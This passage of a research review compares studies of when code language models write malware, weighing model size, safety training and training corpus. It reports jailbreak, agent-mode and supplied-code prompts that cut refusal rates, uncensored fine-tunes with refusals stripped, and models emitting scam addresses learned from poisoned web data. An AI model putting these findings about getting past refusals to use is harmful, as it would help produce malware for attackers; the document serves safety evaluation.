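Refusals widen the gap between the 27B and 122B models. The 122B model refused in 62% of its runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts, compared with 27% for the 27B model. Among Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of non-refused runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from extra parameters.

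Early models often failed even at simple malware. *MalGEN* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in 2024 to generate 400 malware variants, of which only 211 compiled. *ORCAGen* (Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues, 2026), a later defensive study, gave five models reference material on malware and asked them for small test programs and for code to counter those programs. GPT-5.5 needed the fewest corrections of the five, which included the older GPT-4o, and the researchers never saw it call a nonexistent system function. The models did not all receive the reference material in the same way, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the models themselves, let alone from their size.

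Further training can close much of the remaining gap for a specific task. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were not accurate enough to write working malware in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. They then trained four such models on descriptions of real malicious scripts paired with the code. In a sandbox, 48.4% of the scripts from the best model, which had 7 billion parameters, set off exactly the same detection rules as the real malware they were meant to reproduce. The figure for the only 9-billion-parameter model tested was 41.3%.

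The scripts were at most about 250 lines long, so the result is limited evidence about large malicious projects, where a bigger model might still have a clear advantage. For short scripts, a person with suitable training data doesn't need a large model.

### When a capable model refuses

One objection to this argument is that ability does no harm in a model that reliably refuses. If R is 1, the product is zero however large Q is. Claude Opus came close to this in RedCode. Guo and colleagues count it among the models with strong coding ability, but it refused 98.9% of the malware requests and its accuracy was 1.3%. GPT-4 refused 13.8% and its accuracy was 65.0%. Both models could program well, and the difference in harm came almost entirely from refusals.

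I think this reply succeeds against the claim that larger models are more dangerous simply because they are larger.

The argument that refusals offset greater capability is less convincing when refusals are unreliable, because each missed refusal does more harm when the model is more capable. In RedCode, GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of direct malware requests but only 30.6% when it worked as an agent, and its accuracy rose from zero to 32.5%. OpenAI's o1 refused 70% of MalwareBench's original requests, but its answers to the rest averaged 3.9 out of 4.

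The formula can be used to calculate how much more often a more capable model must refuse to avoid doing more expected harm. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B would have had to refuse about 56% of the altered requests to do no more expected harm than the 7B version, but it refused 38%.

Expected harm per request also understates what a persistent user can get, because the user needs only one working program and can then copy it as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 1.1% chance of getting past Claude Opus, 63 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same request every time, but a low average still protects less against someone who keeps trying than against someone who tries once.

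Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because their refusals are easier to remove than their ability. Saha and colleagues needed malicious multi-file projects for another part of their benchmark, so they had an uncensored 24-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on data without refusals, write 182 of them. After static analysis, a VirusTotal check and a manual review, 180 remained. Once someone has removed the refusals, R is close to zero and the harm depends almost entirely on how well the model can code.

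## The case that safety training matters most

Refusals may be what keeps a capable model from writing malware, and the simplest explanation for them is that developers train models to refuse. If so, a small model with safety training should refuse far more often than a large one without it, and models of the same size should refuse at very different rates if their safety training differs.

### Sixteen models and 155 malware requests

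The most direct comparison is in *Red-Teaming Code LLMs for Malware Generation* (Ionescu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Ionescu wrote 155 requests for help creating, spreading or hiding malware and sent each one three times to 16 open models with 7 to 141 billion parameters, which produced 465 replies per model.

A judge model, Llama 3 70B, labeled each reply based on whether it showed awareness of an ethical or legal problem and whether its content could do harm. Refusals and harmless alternatives both counted as a pass, and a harmful answer without a warning counted as a fail.

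Ionescu also labelled 155 replies by hand to check the judge. The kappa was 0.915, which corresponds to 147 matching labels. All 155 replies came from one model, Dolphin, and only 28 were passes, so this check is less informative about models that mostly refuse. The judge, Llama 3 70B, was also one of the 16 models, so it graded its own replies.

| Model | Parameters | Pass | Warning | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
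| Qwen2 72B | 72.7B | 413 | 43 | 9 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 8.5B | 404 | 28 | 33 |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 7.2B | 392 | 64 | 9 |
| WizardLM 2 8x22B | 141B | 392 | 64 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0B | 368 | 55 | 42 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.5B | 354 | 42 | 69 |
| Phind CodeLlama 34B | 33.7B | 352 | 92 | 21 |
| Phi 3 medium | 14B | 352 | 101 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7B | 346 | 87 | 32 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.6B | 344 | 103 | 18 |
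| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7.2B | 331 | 119 | 15 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141B | 322 | 101 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6B | 316 | 120 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7.2B | 273 | 151 | 41 |
| Dolphin 2.6 8x7B | 46.7B | 89 | 260 | 116 |
| StarCoder2 15B Instruct | 16B | 0 | 12 | 453 |

Fourteen models passed between 59% and 89% of the time. Dolphin, an uncensored fine-tune, passed 19% of the time, and StarCoder2 Instruct never did. The exact order in the middle of the table means little, because chance would typically move a count near 350 by about 9 passes if replies were independent, and by about 16 if a model always gave the same kind of reply to the same request. Chance cannot explain the gap between Mistral 7B v0.3 and Dolphin, which is 184 passes.

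StarCoder2's result of zero also supports the earlier suspicion that many of the refusals Li and colleagues recorded for its base version were non-answers. The two tests used different requests and judges, but a model seems unlikely to lose so much caution just by learning to follow instructions.

### How much size explains

Ionescu found a correlation of 0.11 between model size and passes, so size accounts for about 1% of the variation. Ionescu judged the question of size inconclusive, which is fair because 16 models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The later Delft study of 70 models found a weak trend towards more refusals in larger models, which is well within the 95% confidence interval of about -0.41 to 0.57 for Ionescu's result.

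Comparisons within model families also give little support to the case for size. Qwen2 passed more often at 72B than at 7B, but Llama 3 passed less often at 70B than at 8B, and Mixtral less often at 8x22B than at 8x7B. The larger Llama model gave fewer harmful answers without a warning than the smaller one (29 against 42), but it passed less often because it gave more than twice as many harmful answers with a warning.

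The two WizardLM models have identical rows, which may be an error. Even if both had the same underlying rates, two sets of 465 independent replies would give the same three counts only about once in 280 tries. The correlation falls to about 0.00 without the larger WizardLM model and rises to about 0.15 without the smaller one.

### How much safety training explains

StarCoder2 Instruct and Dolphin are the clearest cases of models without refusal training. StarCoder2 Instruct's makers describe none, and Dolphin's maker deliberately left refusals out of its training data. To see how much of the variation refusal training accounts for, we split the models into those two and the other fourteen. We calculated the results below ourselves from Ionescu's counts.

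The average over all 16 models is 315.5 passes. Adding up the squared distance of each model from that average gives a total variation of 190,620. The two models average 44.5 passes and the other fourteen average 354.2, so the variation between the groups is

2 × (44.5 − 315.5)² + 14 × (354.2 − 315.5)² ≈ 167,900.

Dividing by the total shows that the split accounts for about 88% of the variation, compared with 1% for size. Size does not explain this result, since the two models have 16 and 47 billion parameters, well within the range of the others. Among the other fourteen, the correlation between size and passes is only 0.08.

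However, the 88% figure depends on two models with extreme scores, and any split that isolates the lowest scores will appear to explain much of the variation. Separating the two lowest of 16 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve would typically account for 35% to 40% of their variation. A better measure of the evidence is the chance that these two models would get the two lowest scores if refusal training made no difference, which is 1 in 120.

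Which models belong in which group is also debatable. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Mistral-7B-Instruct as lacking explicit alignment training, and Ionescu tested two releases of that model. Phind CodeLlama's maker doesn't mention any safety training. The next table shows how moving these models between groups affects the calculation.

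| Models counted as lacking refusal training | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2 Instruct and Dolphin | 88% |
| Those two and Phind CodeLlama | 55% |
| Those two and both Mistral 7B models | 57% |
| All five | 43% |

Even 43% is far more than size explains, but most of it still comes from the bottom two models. The Mistral 7B models averaged 302 passes, while the other twelve models above Dolphin averaged 363. The difference is in the direction the argument predicts, but it is small. A model can evidently refuse most malware requests without dedicated safety training, perhaps because its instruction examples happened to include some refusals.

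A deeper problem is that nobody has measured the amount of safety training separately from its results. Ionescu describes the models with high pass rates as strongly aligned, partly because of those pass rates. For the fourteen models in the upper group, the thesis has no independent measure of safety training that could explain why one passed 273 times and another 413.

### Fine-tunes without refusals

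Dolphin and Mixtral 8x7B make a cleaner comparison than the full table. Both have 46.7 billion parameters and share the Mixtral base model, so neither size nor the original training corpus can explain why one passed 89 times and the other 346. They differ in their later training. Eric Hartford, who made Dolphin, filtered refusals out of its fine-tuning data.

The test may slightly exaggerate the gap. Ionescu used Dolphin while drafting the requests and revised them based on its replies, which could have favoured requests that Dolphin was willing to answer. This bias seems unlikely to account for a difference of 55 percentage points.

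Al-Kaswan and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger comparison, where the Hermes, OpenHermes and Dolphin fine-tunes were mostly more harmful than the models they came from. Nous Research tunes its Hermes models to follow instructions neutrally without refusing on moral grounds, and the OpenHermes and Dolphin datasets leave out refusals and moral commentary. By contrast, Perplexity's fine-tunes of Llama 3 and 3.1 behaved much like the originals. Further training therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals, and the content of the new examples seems to matter more than retraining itself.

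The results within model families in that study support the same conclusion. The Llama 3 and 3.1 models all behaved quite similarly, as did Mistral's models. Google's first Gemma models sometimes refused outright and sometimes gave harmful information, while the Gemma 2 models did little of either and mostly offered a harmless alternative. That shift between generations looks like a change in Google's training policy, although Google may have changed the corpus too.

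Models specialised in code did not consistently rank high or low for harmful answers. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked the 70 models from fewest plain harmful answers to most, the three code models came 20th, 49th and 62nd.

These two Delft studies are not independent. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen supervised the thesis and co-wrote the larger study, in which they thank Ionescu for helping to develop the prompts. Both collections contain 155 malware prompts, so the prompts are probably the same, perhaps with some edits. If they are unusually easy for safety-trained models to recognise as harmful, both studies share that bias.

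Uncensored models also vary in how often they show caution. Dolphin gave harmful content in 81% of its replies but acknowledged an ethical or legal problem in 75%, so it often flagged a problem and helped anyway. StarCoder2 acknowledged a problem in under 3% of its replies. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the remaining caution in models like Dolphin comes either from alignment left over from the original model or from refusals that the filter missed.

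### What makers disclose

BigCode, the open research project that released StarCoder2 Instruct, calls the model's training method "self-aligned". *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for teaching a model to follow programming instructions with examples that the model wrote itself, although it sounds like a form of safety training. Ionescu describes the practice similarly, but tentatively suggests from the test results that it amplifies whatever safety alignment a model already has.

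The method starts with ordinary Python functions from public code. The base model lists the programming concepts in each function, creates a new task from them, and writes several solutions with tests. A program runs the tests in a sandbox and discards the solutions that fail. The model then trains on the rest.

Nothing in this process teaches the model to refuse, and the filter probably removes any refusals, because they contain no code that could pass a test. Malicious requests should also be rare, because the tasks come from everyday functions. The model therefore trains on tens of thousands of instructions, practically all of them answered with a working program. The section on risks in BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1* model card covers output formats and other programming languages, refers readers to the base model's card for other risks, and describes no safety training.

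Google took a different approach with CodeGemma and its parent model, Gemma. According to Ionescu's summary of Gemma's technical report, Google filtered unsafe content from the training data, then used supervised examples and reinforcement learning to make the model less harmful. In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Google says it held Gemma to a stricter standard on abuse than its own hosted models, because fewer safeguards are available once a model is open. CodeGemma's model card also describes red teaming and tests of autonomous hacking ability.

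In the thesis, CodeGemma passed 404 times and Gemma 1.1, which is the same size, passed 354 times. Training on code evidently did not weaken the parent model's refusals, and CodeGemma may even have become better at recognising malware requests.

The next table compares what several makers have said about their models. The last column is blank for models that Ionescu did not test.

| Model | Stated safety training | Stated safety testing | Passes out of 465 |
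|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B Instruct (2024) | None | None | 0 |
| Phind CodeLlama 34B v2 (2023) | None | "Very limited testing" of any kind | 352 |
| CodeGemma 7B (2024) | Filtering, supervised examples and reinforcement learning for its parent, Gemma | Red teaming, content safety and hacking ability | 404 |
| Code Llama Instruct (2023) | Llama 2's safety dialogues, and safe replies to adversarial and code-specific prompts | Red teaming, including malware requests | |
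| Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) | In-house data partly aimed at safety behaviour | No refusal rate | |

Three of the five models in the table fit the argument or at least don't conflict with it, but Phind CodeLlama doesn't fit. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next says less about safety training than Meta published about Code Llama in 2023, so disclosure has not clearly improved since then.

### Code Llama before and after

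Meta's Code Llama has the most fully documented safety training of the five. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) made the base version by further training Llama 2's foundation model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, on code. They then made the Instruct version by training on a mixture that included Llama 2's instruction data, which contained thousands of supervised dialogues and millions of replies that a scoring model had selected. This data covered both helpfulness and safety.

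The researchers tested both versions for toxic text about minority groups.

| Size | Toxic replies, base version | Toxic replies, Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22.6% | 0.04% |
| 13B | 22.5% | 0.01% |
| 34B | 17.6% | 0.00% |

Increasing the base model's size from 7B to 34B lowered its rate of toxic replies by 5 percentage points. Instruct training brought the rate almost to zero at every size. Learning to follow instructions probably doesn't fully explain the effect of this training, because the instruction-tuned versions of two other 7B models, Falcon and MPT, still gave toxic replies 7.9% and 16.3% of the time.

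This is strong evidence about toxicity, but toxic language is much easier to spot than malicious code. For malware, Rozière and colleagues relied on red teaming by 25 Meta employees, some of them experts in malware or offensive security. The Instruct model refused to help with ransomware, but it wrote a script to encrypt a user's files when the prompt included no malicious purpose, since such a script has legitimate uses.

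The Code Llama paper also compared the model's replies to malicious code requests with ChatGPT's, and found Code Llama safer. However, it rated the replies with Llama 2's safety scoring model. Similar models had helped to choose Code Llama's training examples, which gave Code Llama an advantage in the comparison.

Rozière and colleagues report that longer fine-tuning tended to reduce coding performance because the instruction data put safety first. A company whose customers choose code models by their programming scores therefore has a reason to do less safety training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of loss to be worst in smaller models. If so, makers of small models have the strongest reason to limit safety training, which would make small models look less safe even if size had no direct effect on refusal.

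Li and colleagues found that Code Llama refused far more malware requests at 70B than at 7B, but the paper also shows that the two models differed in more than size. Meta trained the 70B model months after the others and on twice as much code data, and it built the 70B Instruct version on the Python specialist instead of the general code model. The methods were only "roughly the same", so some of the increase in refusals could come from these training differences.

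### Where Phind's refusals came from

Phind CodeLlama passed 352 times, about the same as models with documented safety training. Ionescu suggests that it inherited its caution from Llama 2, for which Meta used human feedback, adversarial training and red teaming. If that were right, the effects of safety training would persist in a derived model even after two long rounds of training on code.

The model's ancestry does not support this explanation. Meta applied human feedback to the chat version of Llama 2, while Code Llama descends from the foundation version. Rozière and colleagues added Llama 2's safety data only when they made Code Llama Instruct. In its first model card, Phind states that it fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions, and does not mention the Instruct version. In the card for the version that Ionescu tested, Phind states that it trained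 this first model further on 1.5 billion tokens of programming data. The line of descent is therefore

Llama 2 foundation → Code Llama 34B → Phind v1 → Phind v2,

and the documented safety training took place on other branches.

The toxicity results also suggest that Code Llama could inherit little safety from the Llama 2 foundation model. Llama 2's 34B foundation model gave toxic replies 21.2% of the time and the base Code Llama 17.6%, while the rate for the chat version of Llama 2 was close to zero.

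Phind's refusals must have another source, most likely its fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues note that many developers tune code models on text written by stronger proprietary models, a practice called distillation. If a safety-trained chatbot wrote some of Phind's solutions, they could have included its refusals or cautious tone. Phind calls the dataset proprietary and doesn't say who wrote the solutions, so this is a guess. Distillation would explain why Phind differs so much from StarCoder2 Instruct, whose makers deliberately avoided it.

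Llama 2's general training text is another possible source of the refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that Qwen's pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, which they take as a sign of partial alignment before release. A base model trained on text containing many refusals might produce them once it learns to hold a conversation. Testing the same 155 requests on Code Llama 34B and both Phind versions would show at which step the refusals appeared.

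Code Llama Instruct and Phind together suggest that refusals can pass from one model to another through training examples as well as through parameters. Perplexity's models suggest that a model that already refuses can keep doing so after fine-tuning. A developer who starts from a base model can still introduce refusals, perhaps unintentionally, by training it on a safer model's replies. A model card that names only the parent model can therefore be a poor guide to how cautious the new model will be.

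### What safety training changes inside a model

Comparisons between models show that later training affects refusal, but they don't show whether it changes anything about the ability to produce harmful content. To find out, Orgad and colleagues examined the parameters of general-purpose models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

They first collected harmful replies from jailbroken versions of each model. For every parameter W they then calculated

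score = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L measures how unlikely the model is to produce those replies. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus the score. A strongly negative score therefore marks a parameter that helps the model to produce harmful text. The researchers set the most important of these parameters to zero, but spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the models' parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8B model, sharply reduced harmful replies, even under strong jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, including ordinary coding, but followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests. Removing parameters identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful reply seem to depend on some of the same parameters.

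This clean separation appeared mainly in models with safety training. In pretrained models, removing harmful ability usually also damaged useful ability. Orgad and colleagues tracked the separation across successive training checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B. After pretraining and supervised instruction tuning, the apparent separation depended mostly on refusals and collapsed once the researchers disabled them. A deeper separation appeared at the next stage, when the model learned to prefer aligned replies over misaligned ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed no separation with its refusals disabled.

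That last result may explain how the Mistral 7B models passed most of Ionescu's requests without explicit alignment training. They may have learned to refuse from their instruction examples, without the internal change that preference training brings. Nobody has tested this on code models. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of alignment from those of extra training in general.

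The separation was also stronger in larger models. This fits the earlier finding by Ganguli and colleagues that human-feedback training made larger models harder to attack. It also suggests that size may affect how well safety training works, even if size has little effect by itself.

The experiments also help explain why Dolphin often warns users and then helps them. Orgad and colleagues found that recognising harm, explaining it, refusing and producing it rely on largely different parameters, and that disabling refusal leaves the ability to produce harmful text intact. Fine-tuning without refusals could therefore produce a model that recognises a malicious request but seldom declines it. Training a pruned model on harmful examples largely restored its ability to produce harmful text, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge had survived the pruning.

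## The case that the training corpus matters most

The harmful knowledge that survived pruning in those models came from their training corpus. Three claims give the corpus a larger role. The first is that specialising a model in code changes how often it refuses, and the second is that removing malware from the corpus makes a model safer. The third, which has the best evidence, is that a contaminated corpus leads a model to write harmful code that nobody requested.

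### Requests in words and requests in code

The most detailed test of code input is *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024). Its 473 prompts, built from code in 392 malware-related GitHub repositories, cover 11 kinds of malicious program. In 282 of the prompts, the user describes the program in words. In the other 191, the user supplies malicious code and asks the model to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language. *RMCBench* tested nine general models and two code models, all instruction-tuned.

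On average, the models refused 40.36% of requests made in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied malicious code. The table breaks down these figures and includes results for three of the models.

| What the model receives | Prompts | All 11 models | Llama 2 13B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description with words such as "virus" or "attack" | 80 | 61% | 89% | 79% | 81% |
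| A description without such words | 102 | 28% | 70% | 19% | 44% |
| A description without such words, inside a jailbreak | 100 | 36% | 52% | 55% | 76% |
| Malicious code to complete | 100 | 15% | 28% | 7% | 14% |
| Malicious code to translate | 91 | 7% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

GPT-4 labelled the replies, and two of the researchers checked 269 of its labels. They agreed with 237, or 88%. The paper reports 96.2% because it weights the accuracy for each label by how often GPT-4 used that label. In 27 of the 32 disagreements, GPT-4 had labelled a non-answer as harmful, so weak models look more dangerous in this test than they are. In MalwareBench, their non-answers can make them look more cautious.

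Models seem to react more to suspicious words than to what a program would do. The average refusal rate fell by more than half without those words. Six of the eleven models refused more often when the description came inside a jailbreak, probably because the jailbreak looked suspicious.

Chen, Ning and colleagues think safety training is partly to blame for the low refusal rates on supplied code. The datasets that developers commonly use to teach refusal are almost entirely ordinary language and contain little malicious code. A model trained on them may learn to refuse a request for ransomware but not to refuse when it is given ransomware code.

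Some caution carries over from requests in words to requests with supplied code. Across the 11 models, the two refusal rates have a correlation of 0.57, just short of the 0.60 needed for significance with so few models. But the amount varies widely. MPT-7B refused 44% of requests in words and 34% of those with supplied code, while Code Llama refused 49% and 4%. Meta's safety examples for Code Llama included prompts about code, but these may have been requests in words for a program, which would explain why they helped so little with supplied code.

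The researchers also suggest, without support from their figures, that long inputs distract a model from a program's malicious purpose. The percentages they report for different input lengths add up to 100%, so they are shares of all refusals, not refusal rates. For translation, inputs of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the prompts but 22% of the refusals, so models refused them nearly twice as often as average. Only about 11 prompts were that long, so this is weak evidence either way.

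A low refusal rate is also less alarming when users supply the code than when they describe what they want in words. Someone who asks for a translation already has the malware, and the gaps that models had to fill averaged only 3.8 lines. These tests are better at showing whether a model recognises malicious code than how much harm its help would do.

### Do code models refuse less?

Chen, Ning and colleagues conclude that training on code may weaken a model's resistance to malicious requests. For example, Llama 2 13B refused 48.84% of all 473 prompts, while Code Llama 13B, which is the same size, refused 30.66%. They also found that the larger model in a series refused more. Llama 2 7B refused 38.27%, less than the 13B version, and GPT-3.5 refused 18.39% compared with 35.73% for GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model. They therefore recommend using the largest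 model that a developer's resources allow.

Llama 2 refused 86 more prompts than Code Llama, and descriptions without telltale words account for 52 of that difference. Such descriptions read much like ordinary programming tasks, which Code Llama had seen far more of in training. A code corpus could plausibly lower refusals this way, since a model that has learned to complete every specification may need clearer signs of harm before it refuses.

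However, Llama 2 and Code Llama differ in their safety training as well as their corpus. The test also included a third 13B model, Tulu 2, a general model that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama 2 foundation model. It refused 3%. The gap in refusal rates between Llama 2 and Tulu 2, the two general models, is much larger than the gap between Llama 2 and Code Llama, so differences in later training can easily outweigh the effect of a code corpus.

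The two code models actually refused more of the prompts on average than the nine general models, 37% against 27%. DeepSeek-Coder 7B had the second-highest refusal rate of all eleven models, 44.19%. The code models' higher average comes entirely from requests in words, of which they refused 57%, against 37% for the general models. When the prompt supplied malicious code, they refused 8% and the general models 12%. With only two code models, all of these differences are weak evidence.

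*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a benchmark from Meta, also found that Code Llama complied more than Llama 2. The researchers gave seven models 1,000 requests for help with ten categories of cyberattack, running each prompt three times per model. On average, the models complied with 52% of requests. The researchers suggest that Code Llama complied more because it is better at coding and may have received less safety training.

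The first of these reasons is hard to dismiss because of how replies were scored. A reply counted as harmful only if the model had not refused and a judge model rated the reply as helpful to an attacker. If Llama 2 and Code Llama had attempted the same requests, Code Llama would still have scored worse, because more of its attempts would have been useful. The result is therefore closer to a measure of expected harm than to a refusal rate.

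In MalwareBench, Li and colleagues report the opposite result. Code models refused 70.56% of the original requests, and general models refused 51.19%. The code figure is an average of only five models. Non-answers from weak code models don't explain the difference, since leaving out the weakest, CodeGen 350M, raises the average to 71.8%. Without the strictest, Code Llama 70B, which refused 89.69%, the average is 65.8%.

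The mix of models in each group seems to explain the gap better. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large had refusal rates of only 25% and 32%, which pulled down the average for general models. The seven general models in the published table actually average 54.4%, so the gap is 16 points instead of 19. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine.

The gap nearly disappears in the larger comparison of 29 models on altered requests. In the published results, the 15 code models refused 48.7% on average and the 14 general models 50.6%. Non-answers affect this comparison slightly, since leaving out the six code models that gave the poorest replies lowers the code average to 46.4%.

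Comparing a general model with a code model from the same maker removes some of the differences between companies. The next table shows four such pairs. The last row comes from Ionescu's malware requests and counts harmless alternatives as refusals.

| Pair | General model | Code model | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B | 49% | 31% | RMCBench |
| DeepSeek-V2 Chat and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both 236B | 43% | 54% | MalwareBench, altered requests |
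| Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Coder-Turbo, sizes unpublished | 45% | 59% | MalwareBench, altered requests |
| Gemma 1.1 7B and CodeGemma 7B | 76% | 87% | Ionescu |

The code model refused more than its general-purpose counterpart in three of the four pairs. Over half of the gap in the DeepSeek pair comes from a single jailbreak that the code model refused every time, so that result is weaker than it looks. But the evidence that code models refuse less comes only from the Llama 2 family, in both RMCBench and CyberSecEval. That family is also an unusually hard test for a code model, because Llama 2 13B was the most cautious model in RMCBench. Training on code probably has no consistent effect on refusals, and what the developer does after that training decides the result.

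Young and Moody argue that code models should refuse more than general models, because a single failure to refuse can give the user a working program instead of an explanation. They think existing benchmarks can't yet show whether code models meet this standard, partly because test sets mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. This mixing doesn't explain the disagreement between RMCBench and MalwareBench, because Young and Moody classify more than 99% of the prompts they took from each as requests for code.

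### Removing malware from the corpus

If a model learns to write malware from examples, removing them from its training data might help. BigCode tried this with StarCoder2. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the team scanned source code, notebooks, proposed code changes and discussions of bugs with ClamAV, a free antivirus program that looks for patterns found in known malware. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000.

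This scan probably missed a lot. The team left out patterns with a high risk of false alarms. It also did not scan documentation, Stack Overflow, Wikipedia, mathematical web pages, scientific papers or a few small curated datasets, which together supplied about 68 billion of the 15B model's 913 billion tokens. Antivirus programs are also poor at spotting unfamiliar source code, as the RedCode results suggested.

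*StarCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode used a scanning tool to find and remove 654 unsafe files from the first model's data. The paper warns that undetected malicious code may remain and that the model might be able to generate malware. BigCode therefore banned that use in the model's licence, but the ban doesn't stop people who ignore the licence.

Even a perfect malware filter would not have taught StarCoder2 to refuse. Removing a keylogger from the training corpus makes the model slightly less likely to write one, but it adds no example of a refused request. Filtering can therefore make a model worse at writing malware without making it refuse more often. This is consistent with the results for the instruction-tuned StarCoder2, which never passed Ionescu's test despite the filter.

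It's impossible to measure how much ability the filter removed from StarCoder2, because BigCode released no unfiltered version for comparison. It probably removed little. Most malware combines ordinary operations, such as listing files, encrypting them and sending data over a network, and a filter that removed these would also make the model far less useful for legitimate programming.

Filtering malicious code out of the training data might also make it harder for a model to recognise. In RMCBench, models refused 15.82% of prompts with malicious Python but none of those with malicious Bash, a language for controlling a computer from the command line. Chen, Ning and colleagues suggest that models recognise malicious Python better because they were trained on much more Python. If familiarity does help, a model that has never been trained on malware may be worse at recognising what to refuse,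 though nobody has tested this for code.

The StarCoder2 corpus also complicates the earlier comparisons by size. BigCode thought that smaller models should learn from less varied data, so it trained the 3B and 7B models on 17 main programming languages and the 15B model on 619. The 15B model's training data contained 913 billion distinct tokens, and the 3B model's contained 622 billion. A difference between StarCoder2 3B and 15B could therefore come from the data as easily as from the number of parameters.

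### Filtering works better in other subjects

Recent experiments show that filtering training data can remove an ability that depends on specialised knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical ability from models spanning a hundredfold range of scale. They filtered individual tokens, which damaged other abilities less than deleting whole documents did. For the largest models, the filter slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

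The effect grew with scale, which is encouraging because more capable models are a challenge for many other safeguards. The filtered models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical requests. This partly addresses the worry about recognition, although a program's malicious purpose is often less obvious than the subject of a medical question.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering training data can withstand later attempts to restore the removed knowledge. The researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' ability in this area stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens meant to restore it. Refusals in open-weight models are much easier to remove, so filtering the corpus may be a better safeguard against this kind of danger than safety training.

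Neither experiment concerned code, and the results may not transfer. A model can often work out how to write a simple keylogger from ordinary programming knowledge, whereas it can't easily work out how to handle a particular pathogen from general biology. Filtering seems more promising for malware techniques that depend on unusual knowledge, such as evading a particular security product. Removing single tokens or lines could suit code better than deleting whole files, since a harmful function may be part of an otherwise useful project.

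Even with a successful filter on the training data, a user can paste malicious code into the prompt, as in RMCBench, and the model needs only enough skill to complete or translate it. Developers are unlikely to filter out that skill because programmers want it for ordinary work.

### Harmful code that nobody requested

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate trading platform. The script sent his wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money inside, to a fraudulent address. He ran the script and lost about $2,500 within half an hour. Scammers had advertised the address in documentation on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

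In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was an isolated event. They took web pages from two databases of known scams and had language models write programming requests that could plausibly involve each page's content. They gave about 265,000 of these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, and checked every web address in the resulting code with three scam detectors. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

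The researchers built a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from these requests. It contains 1,377 requests that had led all four models to include a malicious address and that human reviewers accepted as normal programming requests. In 342 of them, the request itself names a scam site, so the model may be copying an address from the user. The other 1,035 don't name one, so they are a better test of what a model learned from its corpus.

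Seven models released in 2025 took the harder test. The last two columns are percentages of all 1,377 requests.

| Model | Malicious code when the request names no scam site | Malicious code, all requests | Refused, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8% | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.6% | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.7% | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.7% | 43.4% | 1.3% |
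| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 47.0% | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.8% | 47.3% | 0.9% |

Leaving out the requests that name a scam site barely changes the results, so copying from the user can't be the main cause. DeepSeek included scam links in nearly half of its programs, but the researchers chose these requests because they had led four earlier models to do the same. Even the 4.24% comes from requests modelled on scam pages, so how often this happens to ordinary programmers remains unknown.

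Selection may have inflated the rates for the original four models as well. Every request in the benchmark had triggered GPT-4o once, but only 50% did when the researchers retried them about two months later. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model. Part of the drop could also come from requests that had triggered it by chance the first time.

### Where the addresses came from

The best evidence that the addresses came from training data is that models from different companies produced many of the same ones. In the first experiment, all four models generated addresses at the same 2,029 malicious domains. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared about three quarters of theirs. Three companies that collected data independently from the public web would probably pick up many of the same scams.

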